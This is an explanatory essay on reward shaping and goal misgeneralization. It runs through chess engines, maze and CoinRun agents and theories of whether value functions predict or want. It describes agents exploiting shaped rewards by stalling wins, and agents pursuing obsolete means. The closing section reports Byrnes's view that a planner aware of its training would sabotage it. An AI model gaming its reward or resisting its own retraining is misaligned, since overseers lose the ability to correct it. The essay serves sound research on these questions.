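If the agent gets a bonus for stepping forward but no penalty for stepping back, it gains 1 each time it does both. With enough repetitions, it can collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. A penalty for stepping back equal to the bonus for stepping forward removes this gain.

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this remedy in 1999, in the paper that Klassen's slides present. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds a bonus for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

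$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the bonuses along a path add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \ldots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the bonuses are summed, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. A loop ends in the state where it began, so it earns no net bonus. With a discount, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$.

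The bonuses do not change which policy is best because their total does not depend on the agent's actions. If the task always ends and the final state has a potential of 0, the bonuses from state $s$ onwards total $-\Phi(s)$. Suppose two actions lead to expected total rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and the current state has a potential of 0.5. The bonuses lower these totals to 0.4 and 0.1, so the first action is still better by 0.3. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

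In the three-state example, the potential could even be the whole value function $V_*$. The agent would then get a bonus of 18.6 for reaching the instrumental goal, nothing for staying there and 1.2 for going on to the terminal goal. It would lose 19.8 on returning to the common state. These add up to zero, so the average reward per step is still 0.186 for moving on and −1 for staying. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes direct shaping in general as rewarding the agent for the current level of $\Phi$, and potential-based shaping as rewarding it for an improvement in $\Phi$.

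The guarantee holds for any potential, including a bad estimate of value. This makes it more robust than another harmless kind of reward, the optimal advantage, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, citing 2024 work by Knox and colleagues. The optimal advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The best action always scores 0 and the others score less, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by waiting in a good state. But when Knox and colleagues used learned approximations of the advantage as the reward, agents performed poorly in a set of tasks.

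### A chess agent that earns reward for material

To apply these results to chess, suppose an agent earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, plus 0.01 on each of its moves for every pawn's worth of material it is ahead. If it is a queen ahead and can give checkmate, doing so earns 1 and ends the game. If the checkmate will still be there later, the agent waits, because waiting a move earns an extra 0.09 and it can still collect the 1.

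As long as waiting is safe, making this reward smaller would not remove the incentive to wait. A discount would help only if it were steep enough. At $\gamma = 0.99$, delaying a win by one move reduces its value by 0.01, still much less than 0.09. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem with a robot footballer whose reward for getting the ball may come to outweigh its reward for scoring.

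The fifty-move rule limits the delay, because a game has only a finite number of captures and pawn moves that can restart the count. An agent that planned well enough would stall as long as it could and then give checkmate.

The agent might also choose a draw over a win. Suppose material is level and the agent can either give checkmate now or make a capture that puts it five pawns ahead but locks the board. If it captures, it loses the chance to give checkmate, and the game is drawn after fifty more moves. The table compares four ways of scoring this choice.

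| What the agent counts | Checkmate | Capture and locked board |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result | 1 | 0.5 |
| The result, plus 0.01 per pawn ahead on every move | 1 | 3.0 |
| The result, plus 0.01 per pawn for each change in the lead | 1 | 0.5 |
| Material at the leaves, or the result if the game is over | 1 | 0.947 |

In the second row, the agent collects 0.05 on each of fifty moves, which adds 2.5 to the 0.5 for the draw. Any material reward above 0.002 per pawn per move would make it choose the capture, even if it correctly predicts the draw. Its value function predicts the total reward, including the reward for material, so the capture is consistent with its own estimate. But material has become one of its ends, and a more accurate forecast of the game's result would not change its choice. Searching deeper would only make it better at finding positions where it can hold on to material.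 Singh and Yee's bound on the loss from wrong values does not limit this problem, because it assumes that the reward is right.

The engine in the last row, from the earlier locked-board example, also overrates the capture. But it scores a five-pawn lead at 0.947 whether the search stops after ten moves or forty, so holding the lead longer doesn't raise the score. The error is in its estimate, and a search that reached the draw would correct it.

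The two kinds of agent can look alike in a won game, since both may shuffle their pieces. Rybka failed to finish some easy endings because it scored every winning position the same, but those scores gave it no reason to prefer delay. A tiny bonus for quicker wins would have broken the tie. For the agent that earns 0.09 a move from its extra queen, the bonus would have to be worth more than 0.09 a move. (KataGo's search does count points as well as winning, but only the final margin, so it cannot build up a reward by holding a lead.)

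In the third row, the agent receives 0.05 when it makes the capture and loses it when the game ends. This deduction is necessary because the agent would otherwise receive 1.09 for winning with an extra queen and only 1 for winning with level material. It could then reject a queen sacrifice that is certain to win and choose a slightly riskier line that keeps the queen.

A potential-based bonus has the same effect as a different starting guess, according to *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011). The paper compares two agents that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. One receives the bonus, and the other instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates for state $s$. Given the same experience, they make identical corrections to their estimates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices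 depend only on the differences between the estimates. For a chess agent of this kind, a potential-based bonus for material is equivalent to starting with higher estimates for positions with more material, which the results of its games can then correct.

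## Do agents in other games keep pursuing a means they no longer need?

Clear cases of a useful feature ceasing to be useful are rare in chess, so some researchers have built them in simpler games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where keys were always scarce, then tested it in mazes with more keys than it needed.

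### Keys and chests

The agent moves through a randomly generated maze. It picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it headed for the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while a chest remained unopened.

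Langosco and colleagues did not count the surplus keys. They report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but the two kinds of maze may also differ in how much reward they offer, so the gap doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost by collecting surplus keys. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so spending 20 extra steps on a spare key lowers the value of the last chest by only about 2%. Because the loss is so small, the detour is fairly weak evidence of attachment to keys, like a chess program's capture of a spare rook in a won position. The agent loses a whole chest when it chases the inventory display, but that looks more like a misreading of the screen.

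A mistaken estimate could easily produce this behaviour. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the most chests the agent can open is

$$\min(k, c)$$

If an agent trains in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, each key opens one chest, so a value function that counted keys and ignored chests would make correct predictions throughout training. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same function would predict 10 opened chests instead of 3. It is normal for a value function to give credit to a means, and this becomes an error only when the means no longer helps the agent reach its goal. For example, *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fitted a simple value function to a game about a taxi, and having the passenger aboard emerged as a subgoal.

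However, Langosco and colleagues did not examine the value function of the keys-and-chests agent. They did so only in another game, CoinRun.

### Tracing a value estimate to objects on the screen

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far right of the level. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value function estimates the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

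Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, worked out which objects raise or lower this estimate. They took the activations $a$ of one layer and the function $F$ that computes the value from them, and gave each activation a share of the value:

$$A_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(ta)\,dt$$

The method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual size and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way. These contributions sum to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate and its baseline. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the contributions into a few features, which mostly corresponded to objects in the game. Coins usually raised the value, and buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

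To test these findings, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a given feature. The table shows how often, in 10,000 levels, each version failed because it hit a particular obstacle.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
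| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended obstacle. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the last figure in the bottom row. But the original network hit buzzsaws in 32.2% of levels when the researchers made them invisible, which is more often than the edited network hit visible ones, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. The policy and value outputs also share every layer except the last, so the edits show that the agent's behaviour depends on these features, but not that it depends on the value estimate.

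Hilton and colleagues also searched for moments when the result of an action differed sharply from the prediction, and found two in which the value function misidentified an object. Its estimate rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and fell from 94% to 85% because it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single time step and did not affect what the agent did.

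Some features had effects in the wrong direction. Hilton and colleagues suspect this is because certain objects nearly always appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the right total as long as the coin stays beside the wall. Similarly, several pairs of weights on material and mobility fit equally well if the same side always has both.

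### When the policy ignores the value estimate

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network from the earlier study also ran past moved coins, so its positive credit for coins in ordinary levels did not mean that it would pursue coins placed elsewhere.

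The value function had a similar fault. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. The value function had learned to predict success from the agent's position.

The policy did not follow even this mistaken estimate. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value function seemed to have learned to favor reaching the wall, while the policy seemed to have learned to move right.

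In this case the agent acted against its value estimate. But the training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the value function only to evaluate the policy's actions during training. Once trained, the agent acts from its policy alone, so it never compares the values of stopping and going on. Leela's network also acts from its policy alone when it plays a safe move without search and misses a win.

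### What later studies found

Both studies used small networks and appeared before 2025. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin in a random position in 2% of training levels.

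In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes and the remaining training mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under ordinary training, agents kept failing the test until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests.

Rare examples have little effect because they barely change the average reward. Suppose an agent loses half its reward in mazes with surplus keys because it goes after those keys. If such mazes make up 1% of the training mazes, its average reward falls by at most about 0.5%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that only approximately maximises average reward can leave such a fault in place if the levels that reveal it are rare enough.

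The researchers also tried training the agent more often on mazes where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. When they calculated the best score exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked in all three of their games, as long as there were some revealing levels, however rare. A more practical version, which estimated the best score from the agent's own record, did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. With so few chests, the agent seldom got a high score by luck, so its record gave little sign of how much reward it was missing.

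*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not report how often the agent prefers a useless key, but a related experiment does. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studies Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted into the keys-and-chests game. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could go straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

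The agent's behavior looks more like a routine than an attraction to keys. The network had strongly negative activations for regions the agent had not yet visited, and these faded as the agent collected each object. Setting the activations in a region to zero made the agent avoid that region, whichever object was there. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, apparently because the higher activations resembled those from a later stage of the game. The evidence comes from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and the thesis summary does not report the network's value estimates.

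*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) inspects a value function directly. The researchers used a PPO agent that played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or mining a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health changed. The researchers altered one part of a game state at a time and recorded how the value estimate changed.

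The agent's value estimate depended on whether it could use what it saw. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and in 95.6% of the states tested, the estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe present than with either one alone or neither. Water is more like the surplus keys, because it helps the agent stay healthy but is of little use when the agent has just drunk. In 82.3% of tests, nearby water raised the estimate most when the agent was low on health and had no water left.

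Tools did not have a fixed positive value either. In 89.1% of the pairs Naderi and colleagues tested, giving the agent an inventory from late in a game lowered the value estimate in both the early and late scenes. They think the network uses the inventory to estimate how many rewards remain. Making a tool earns a reward only once, so owning the tool also indicates that this reward is no longer available. This complicates the comparison with keys, which never earn a reward. The agent had also experienced thirst and fullness many times in training, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had never encountered a surplus of keys.

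The agent's behaviour mostly agreed with its value estimates. It ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, which stops the game without a penalty. The value estimate was negative just before 71.8% of these endings, so by that estimate, ending the game was better than continuing. The estimate was not negative before the other 28.2%, which could be accidents or further conflicts between policy and value.

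### Which measurement would explain the surplus keys

The agent could collect surplus keys because its value function overrates them, because its policy collects them out of habit even though its value function doesn't overrate them, or because it prefers keys to chests. Retraining doesn't show which explanation is right, since training on enough mazes with surplus keys should correct the behaviour in all three cases.

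A better test would compare the agent's value estimates with its choices. Suppose the agent holds one key, one chest remains, and a spare key lies 20 steps out of the way. Opening a chest earns 1, so no correct estimate of the remaining reward can exceed 1. Fetching the spare key first delays the reward and reduces its value by about 2%. If the value function assigns 1.7 to the position after the agent takes the spare key, it has overrated the key. If it correctly rates the detour below going straight to the chest, but the agent takes the key anyway, the mistake is not in the value function.

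The researcher would have to compare the positions after each choice, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela, because an estimate made before the choice may already account for the agent's detour.

The value function might be accurate whether an agent collects keys out of habit or because it prefers them, so its values alone could not distinguish the two. The researcher could also block the usual routes and vary how hard the keys are to reach. An agent that preferred keys should find new routes to them and give up chests if it could get enough keys in return. An agent acting out of habit should adapt less, and might stop collecting keys when the maze looks unfamiliar.

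None of these studies made this comparison in the keys-and-chests game. A mistaken estimate and a habit can occur together, as they do in the CoinRun agent, and either would be enough to explain why an agent collects more keys than it needs. The evidence so far gives no reason to add a preference for keys to the explanation.

### Why chess engines are easier to correct

AlphaZero's self-play covers a wider range of situations than Langosco and colleagues' training mazes did. If AlphaZero wins a useless rook while its opponent prepares checkmate, it loses the game, and the result lowers its estimate for similar positions. Its opponent improves too, so it keeps finding new ways to punish such errors. The maze agent had no opponent, and its training mazes never contained surplus keys. The nearest chess equivalent of surplus keys is the fortress, which ordinary self-play seldom produces.

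Search would correct only some of these faults in the maze agent. If its policy habitually took spare keys but its value function was accurate, comparing the values of the two choices would send the agent straight to the chest. But if the value function gave 1.7 to the position with the spare key, a short search would still choose the key. The search would have to continue past the last chest to show that there was nothing left for the spare key to open.

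## Does a value function express what the agent wants or what it predicts?

Suppose the maze agent's value function gives 1.7 to a position with a useless spare key. One could read that number as a false prediction about chests or as a desire for keys. On the prediction view, a value function is a set of beliefs about results, so a weight on material is no more a desire than a weather forecast is. On the control view, the value function serves as the agent's desires because its scores determine what the agent does.

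### Values as predictions

Sutton and Barto's textbook takes the prediction view, calling values predictions of reward. *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of slides by de Font-Reaulx (2026), applies a version of this view to people and animals. He compares a reward signal to the light that reaches the eye. The brain uses the light to estimate how far away an object is, and he similarly treats reward signals as evidence about "basic value", the quantity that a mind represents and tries to obtain. He concludes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivation aims at tracking the same quantity. The philosopher Carruthers similarly argues that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent how good or bad something is for the animal. On the rival theory, these feelings are commands, such as "more of this!"

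In chess, a value function estimates the result of the game, and its training fits the view that values are predictions. After a loss, training lowers the values of the positions that led to it. This resembles how a person who loses becomes less confident in the opening they played, but usually does not want to win any less.

Anyone who says a value function expresses a prediction still has to specify what it predicts. De Font-Reaulx points out that learning step by step from a signal works if the signal is right on average, but fails if it is systematically misleading, such as a signal that responds to sugar when the goal is to eat healthily. Real game results are right on average, but another engine's scores may not be, so a Stockfish network trained on Leela's scores strictly predicts those scores rather than game results.

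### Values as wants

Byrnes gives the most detailed version of the control view in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which concerns agents that learn a model of the world and use it to plan. He imagines a planner that starts with no desires, and a "demon" that edits its desires. The planner's desires represent the value function, and the demon represents the training algorithm. If the planner gives an event 10 points of desire and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the planner's desire for events of that kind. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desire for whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The system as a whole maximises reward, while the planner pursues whatever it currently desires.

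The demon's edit is the same calculation as a temporal-difference update. Byrnes describes this calculation as changing a desire and de Font-Reaulx describes it as correcting an estimate, so we cannot use the update rule to choose between the two descriptions.

Byrnes uses "desires" to mean whatever leads an agent to choose one option over another when it is considering both. He accepts that this makes "the brain picks the more desirable plan" almost a tautology. By his definition, a program desires a rook if it captures the rook because it expects the capture to win the game. The definition is consistent, but it covers both an agent that wants rooks for their own sake and one that would stop pursuing them as soon as they no longer helped it win.

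Byrnes also explains why a desire can persist after an agent learns more. Once the desire accurately predicts a reward, there is no error left to correct. A child who has learned that candy brings a certain reward may later learn that certain brain signals predict the same reward, but doesn't come to want the signals. Likewise, once counting material predicts the results of nearly all training games, there is little error left to correct.

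Unlike a chess engine, which gets the true result of any finished position its search reaches, his agents cannot look up the true reward for an imagined event and have to predict it from experience.

The control view also depends on whether the agent uses its value function to choose actions. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that developers could read and edit a system's goals through its critic, the part that estimates value. This would work on Stockfish, because its search uses the evaluator's scores to choose moves. Editing the critic would not change what the trained CoinRun agent does, because that agent acts from its policy alone.

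### Separating the forecast from the want

Byrnes describes a variation in which separate parts handle the two roles. One set of learned functions predicts facts about a plan, such as how much food it will bring. A simpler function then scores how desirable the plan is, and it can add points for food when the agent is hungry and subtract them when the agent is full. His later post, *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation*, describes perhaps hundreds or thousands of trained predictors that grade a thought. So even his version of the control view consists largely of predictions.

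The same separation is possible for a chess network that estimates wins, draws and losses separately, as the Leela network in Sandmann and colleagues' study does. Suppose it gives these estimates for two moves:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Score if a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5 | Score if a win counts 3 and a draw 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.500 | 1.40 |
| Solid | 20% | 65% | 15% | 0.525 | 1.25 |

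The program plays the solid move under the usual scoring. If a tournament gives three points for a win and one for a draw, a programmer can change the two weights, and the program then plays the sharp move even though its forecast percentages are the same. Those percentages are predictions, and the weights on them function as wants. AlphaZero's single value combines the two, which is partly why both descriptions seem to fit it.

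Material affects this calculation through the percentages. The agent would want material itself only if the calculation gave material its own weight alongside wins and draws, as KataGo's search does for the number of points.

### What reward does to an agent

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent need not want reward just because its values are predictions of reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may have nothing to do with reward. He imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts litter in a bin. This training strengthens routines for noticing and picking up litter. Even if the AI later works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize it, because training never strengthened thoughts about pressing the button.

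Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the rewarded object is also the only red object, the same training selects equally strongly for agents that go to red things. In chess, selecting for wins is nearly the same as selecting for material, except in positions such as fortresses and sound sacrifices.

A note Turner added in 2023 limits his post to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world, such as the one used on the CoinRun agent. He thinks the main lessons also hold for agents that plan, but that an agent's design will affect which values it acquires. He also discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state and passes reward back from each state to its neighbours until the estimates settle. An agent that follows the finished table has to pursue reward, however far away it is.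 Turner considers this irrelevant to real agents because they cannot try everything. Value iteration is also impractical for the full game of chess, but solved endgame tables give the same result for positions with few pieces, and a program that follows one never gives up a win to keep a rook.

Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. AlphaZero never faces that choice, because winning the game is both the task and the reward. It can, however, face a choice between material and winning, so his argument is most useful in chess as a warning that training for wins can leave an agent pursuing something that merely used to accompany them.

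### The queen that comes out early

In a passage quoted by Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls how the designer of one chess program criticised another: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, since opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no part of the program stated anything like that rule. ("Thinks it should" also leaves open whether this is a belief or a want.)

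Cummins asked what could make such a description true, and gave several possibilities:

- The program considers its weakest pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare early in the game, the program reaches the queen too soon.
- The program tries to control the centre in a clumsy way, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that the goal is then really the opponent's.
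- One of the program's instructions is to bring the queen out early. The program carries it out without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

Cummins does not think that in any of these cases the program believes it should move its queen. He holds that a belief must be represented in the system, serve as a premise in its reasoning, and be open to correction by evidence.

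Smith's program with random leaf scores resembles the clumsy one. The program favors mobility only because of its search, though an observer might say it wants mobility.

A neural network is harder to classify, because it registers a lead in material without storing an explicit rule about it. If a probe finds that a network's activations carry the information "White is a rook ahead", and an intervention shows that later layers use it, that information comes close to meeting Cummins's conditions. The general rule that an extra rook usually wins does not meet them, because it is spread through the network's weights, which the network applies during a game but cannot examine or reason from. The value for the position, say +0.8, is closer to a belief, since the search compares it with other values and revises it after looking further ahead.

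A probe for material can show that the program represents the material on the board, but not that it wants material or even believes that material wins.

### Whether chess programs have goals at all

A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, argues that a chess program isn't even trying to win. After training, the program gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the game nor cheats in return. It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or look for more games to win. The post accepts that the program's legal moves optimise winning or a proxy for it. But many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and few of them would look like "trying to win" in the wider world.

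The post responded to *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI that uses chess as an example. A commenter who worked on the essay at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, not because they have no goals. Anyone could list all their possible outputs and check that none is dangerous. The commenter thought chess shows only that a machine can pursue one end coherently through a long game. The post's defender answered that the narrowness of the training matters, not the number of outputs, and that a language model trained to play chess well would still not acquire a desire to win.

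Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "goal-oriented", and both sides could accept every observation in the post. The post's defender calls a system goal-oriented if a simple goal explains its actions everywhere, including outside the game. The commenter requires only that a goal explain its actions within the game.

Some of those observations are also weak evidence. A program that can output only legal moves will never look for another game, so its failure to do so isn't evidence about what it wants. The lack of feedback shows that the program has stopped learning, but its moves could still be directed at a goal. The claim that a chess program doesn't know which boards belong to the same game is wrong for AlphaZero, whose input includes the seven previous positions.

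The point that many goals fit the same moves is stronger, and it applies within chess too. Playing to win and playing for material lead to the same choice in most positions. But the two goals can favor different moves in some positions, such as fortresses, so researchers can investigate which one the program follows instead of settling the question by definition.

### Means that lapse

According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, the value of an end usually belongs to the event itself, whatever happens later, while the value of a means depends on the future it is expected to lead to. Adding up the values of successive means therefore makes little sense, since it can count the same good outcome several times. (An agent that receives its value estimate as a reward on every move makes this mistake.) A means also loses its value when it no longer serves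 its end. In an example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone.

A value function gives a single number to a position with an extra rook, and that number could be the same whether the rook mattered as a means to winning or as an end in itself. The two cases differ in what would make the number change.

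Three things can change how a chess program values material. Its network may have learned exceptions, such as positions in which AlphaZero gives up its queen. Search can reach the end of the game and replace the network's estimate with the result. Training can alter the weights after the result is known. Freezing the network rules out only training. A frozen Stockfish can still find through search that a capture leads to a draw, but it will have to find this again in the next game. A frozen network that plays without search has only the exceptions it has already learned.

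"Answerable" can also mean that the value can be wrong, even if nothing will ever correct it. A frozen value function is still answerable to the result in this sense, because training fitted it to results and a score of 0.947 for a dead draw is therefore an error. But the error no longer changes the function. The argument that means are harmless because the agent drops them when they stop serving its end holds only if the agent notices the error and responds to it, and a frozen network does this only as far as its search or its learned exceptions allow.

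Continued training restores the correction, but only if the agent meets the positions where the means fails, the training signal reflects the true result, and the network can treat those positions separately.

### Where the views predict different choices

In the earlier example, the evaluator scores a capture that locks the board at 0.947, although the capture leads to a draw, and a quiet move at 0.640. One program chooses between them using only this forecast. Another adds a fixed 0.06 to the forecast for each pawn's worth of material it will be ahead, which is five pawns after the capture and one after the quiet move. We assume that, while learning is on, each drawn game moves the forecast for the locked position a fifth of the way towards 0.5, and that nothing else changes.

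| Situation | Forecast alone: capture / quiet move | With the bonus for material: capture / quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.947 / 0.640 | 1.247 / 0.700 |
| After six draws, learning off | 0.947 / 0.640 | 1.247 / 0.700 |
| After six draws, learning on | 0.617 / 0.640 | 0.917 / 0.700 |
| Once the search reaches the draw | 0.500 / 0.640 | 0.800 / 0.700 |

Both programs choose the capture in the top two rows, so you can't tell which kind a program is by watching it while it is frozen and never sees the result. In the bottom two rows, the program with only a forecast switches to the quiet move. The other keeps capturing even though its own forecast favors the quiet move, and it would do so even if it knew the quiet move's true value of 0.7. Stockfish behaves like the program in the left column when its search reaches a draw, but that is because programmers built the search that way,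 not because of anything the network learned.

Supporters of the prediction view and the control view can agree on every number in the table. For the program with only a forecast, they disagree about whether to call 0.947 a belief or a want. That dispute is about words, but whether a program has the bonus is a question of fact.

The two views can differ more clearly when the rules change. De Font-Reaulx holds that reasoning can revise a value directly. For example, someone who wants a donut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories. A player who reasoned this way could lower the value of a knight after reading the rules of Pawn-sideways chess. In Byrnes's simplest picture, the planner can make its values more consistent with one another, but only the demon can systematically redirect them, and it needs actual rewards to do that. AlphaZero is closer to Byrnes's picture, because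 its programmers can give the search the new rules at once, but the network keeps its old values until it trains on new games. A supporter of the prediction view could reply that the network is a forecaster that has no access to the rule change, and with that reply the two views again imply the same moves.

They differ most over agents that can influence their own training. Byrnes expects a planner that knows about the demon to sabotage it by default, because new desires would not serve the old ones. He notes that people accept some such changes and not others. Someone may not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much gradually ceasing to love their children. If values are only estimates, an agent seems to have no reason to protect them from genuine evidence. De Font-Reaulx adds that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not manufacture its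 own reward signals either, since that would be like creating an optical illusion to fool itself. Chess programs cannot provide evidence on this point, because they have no representation of their own training and do not choose moves to affect it.
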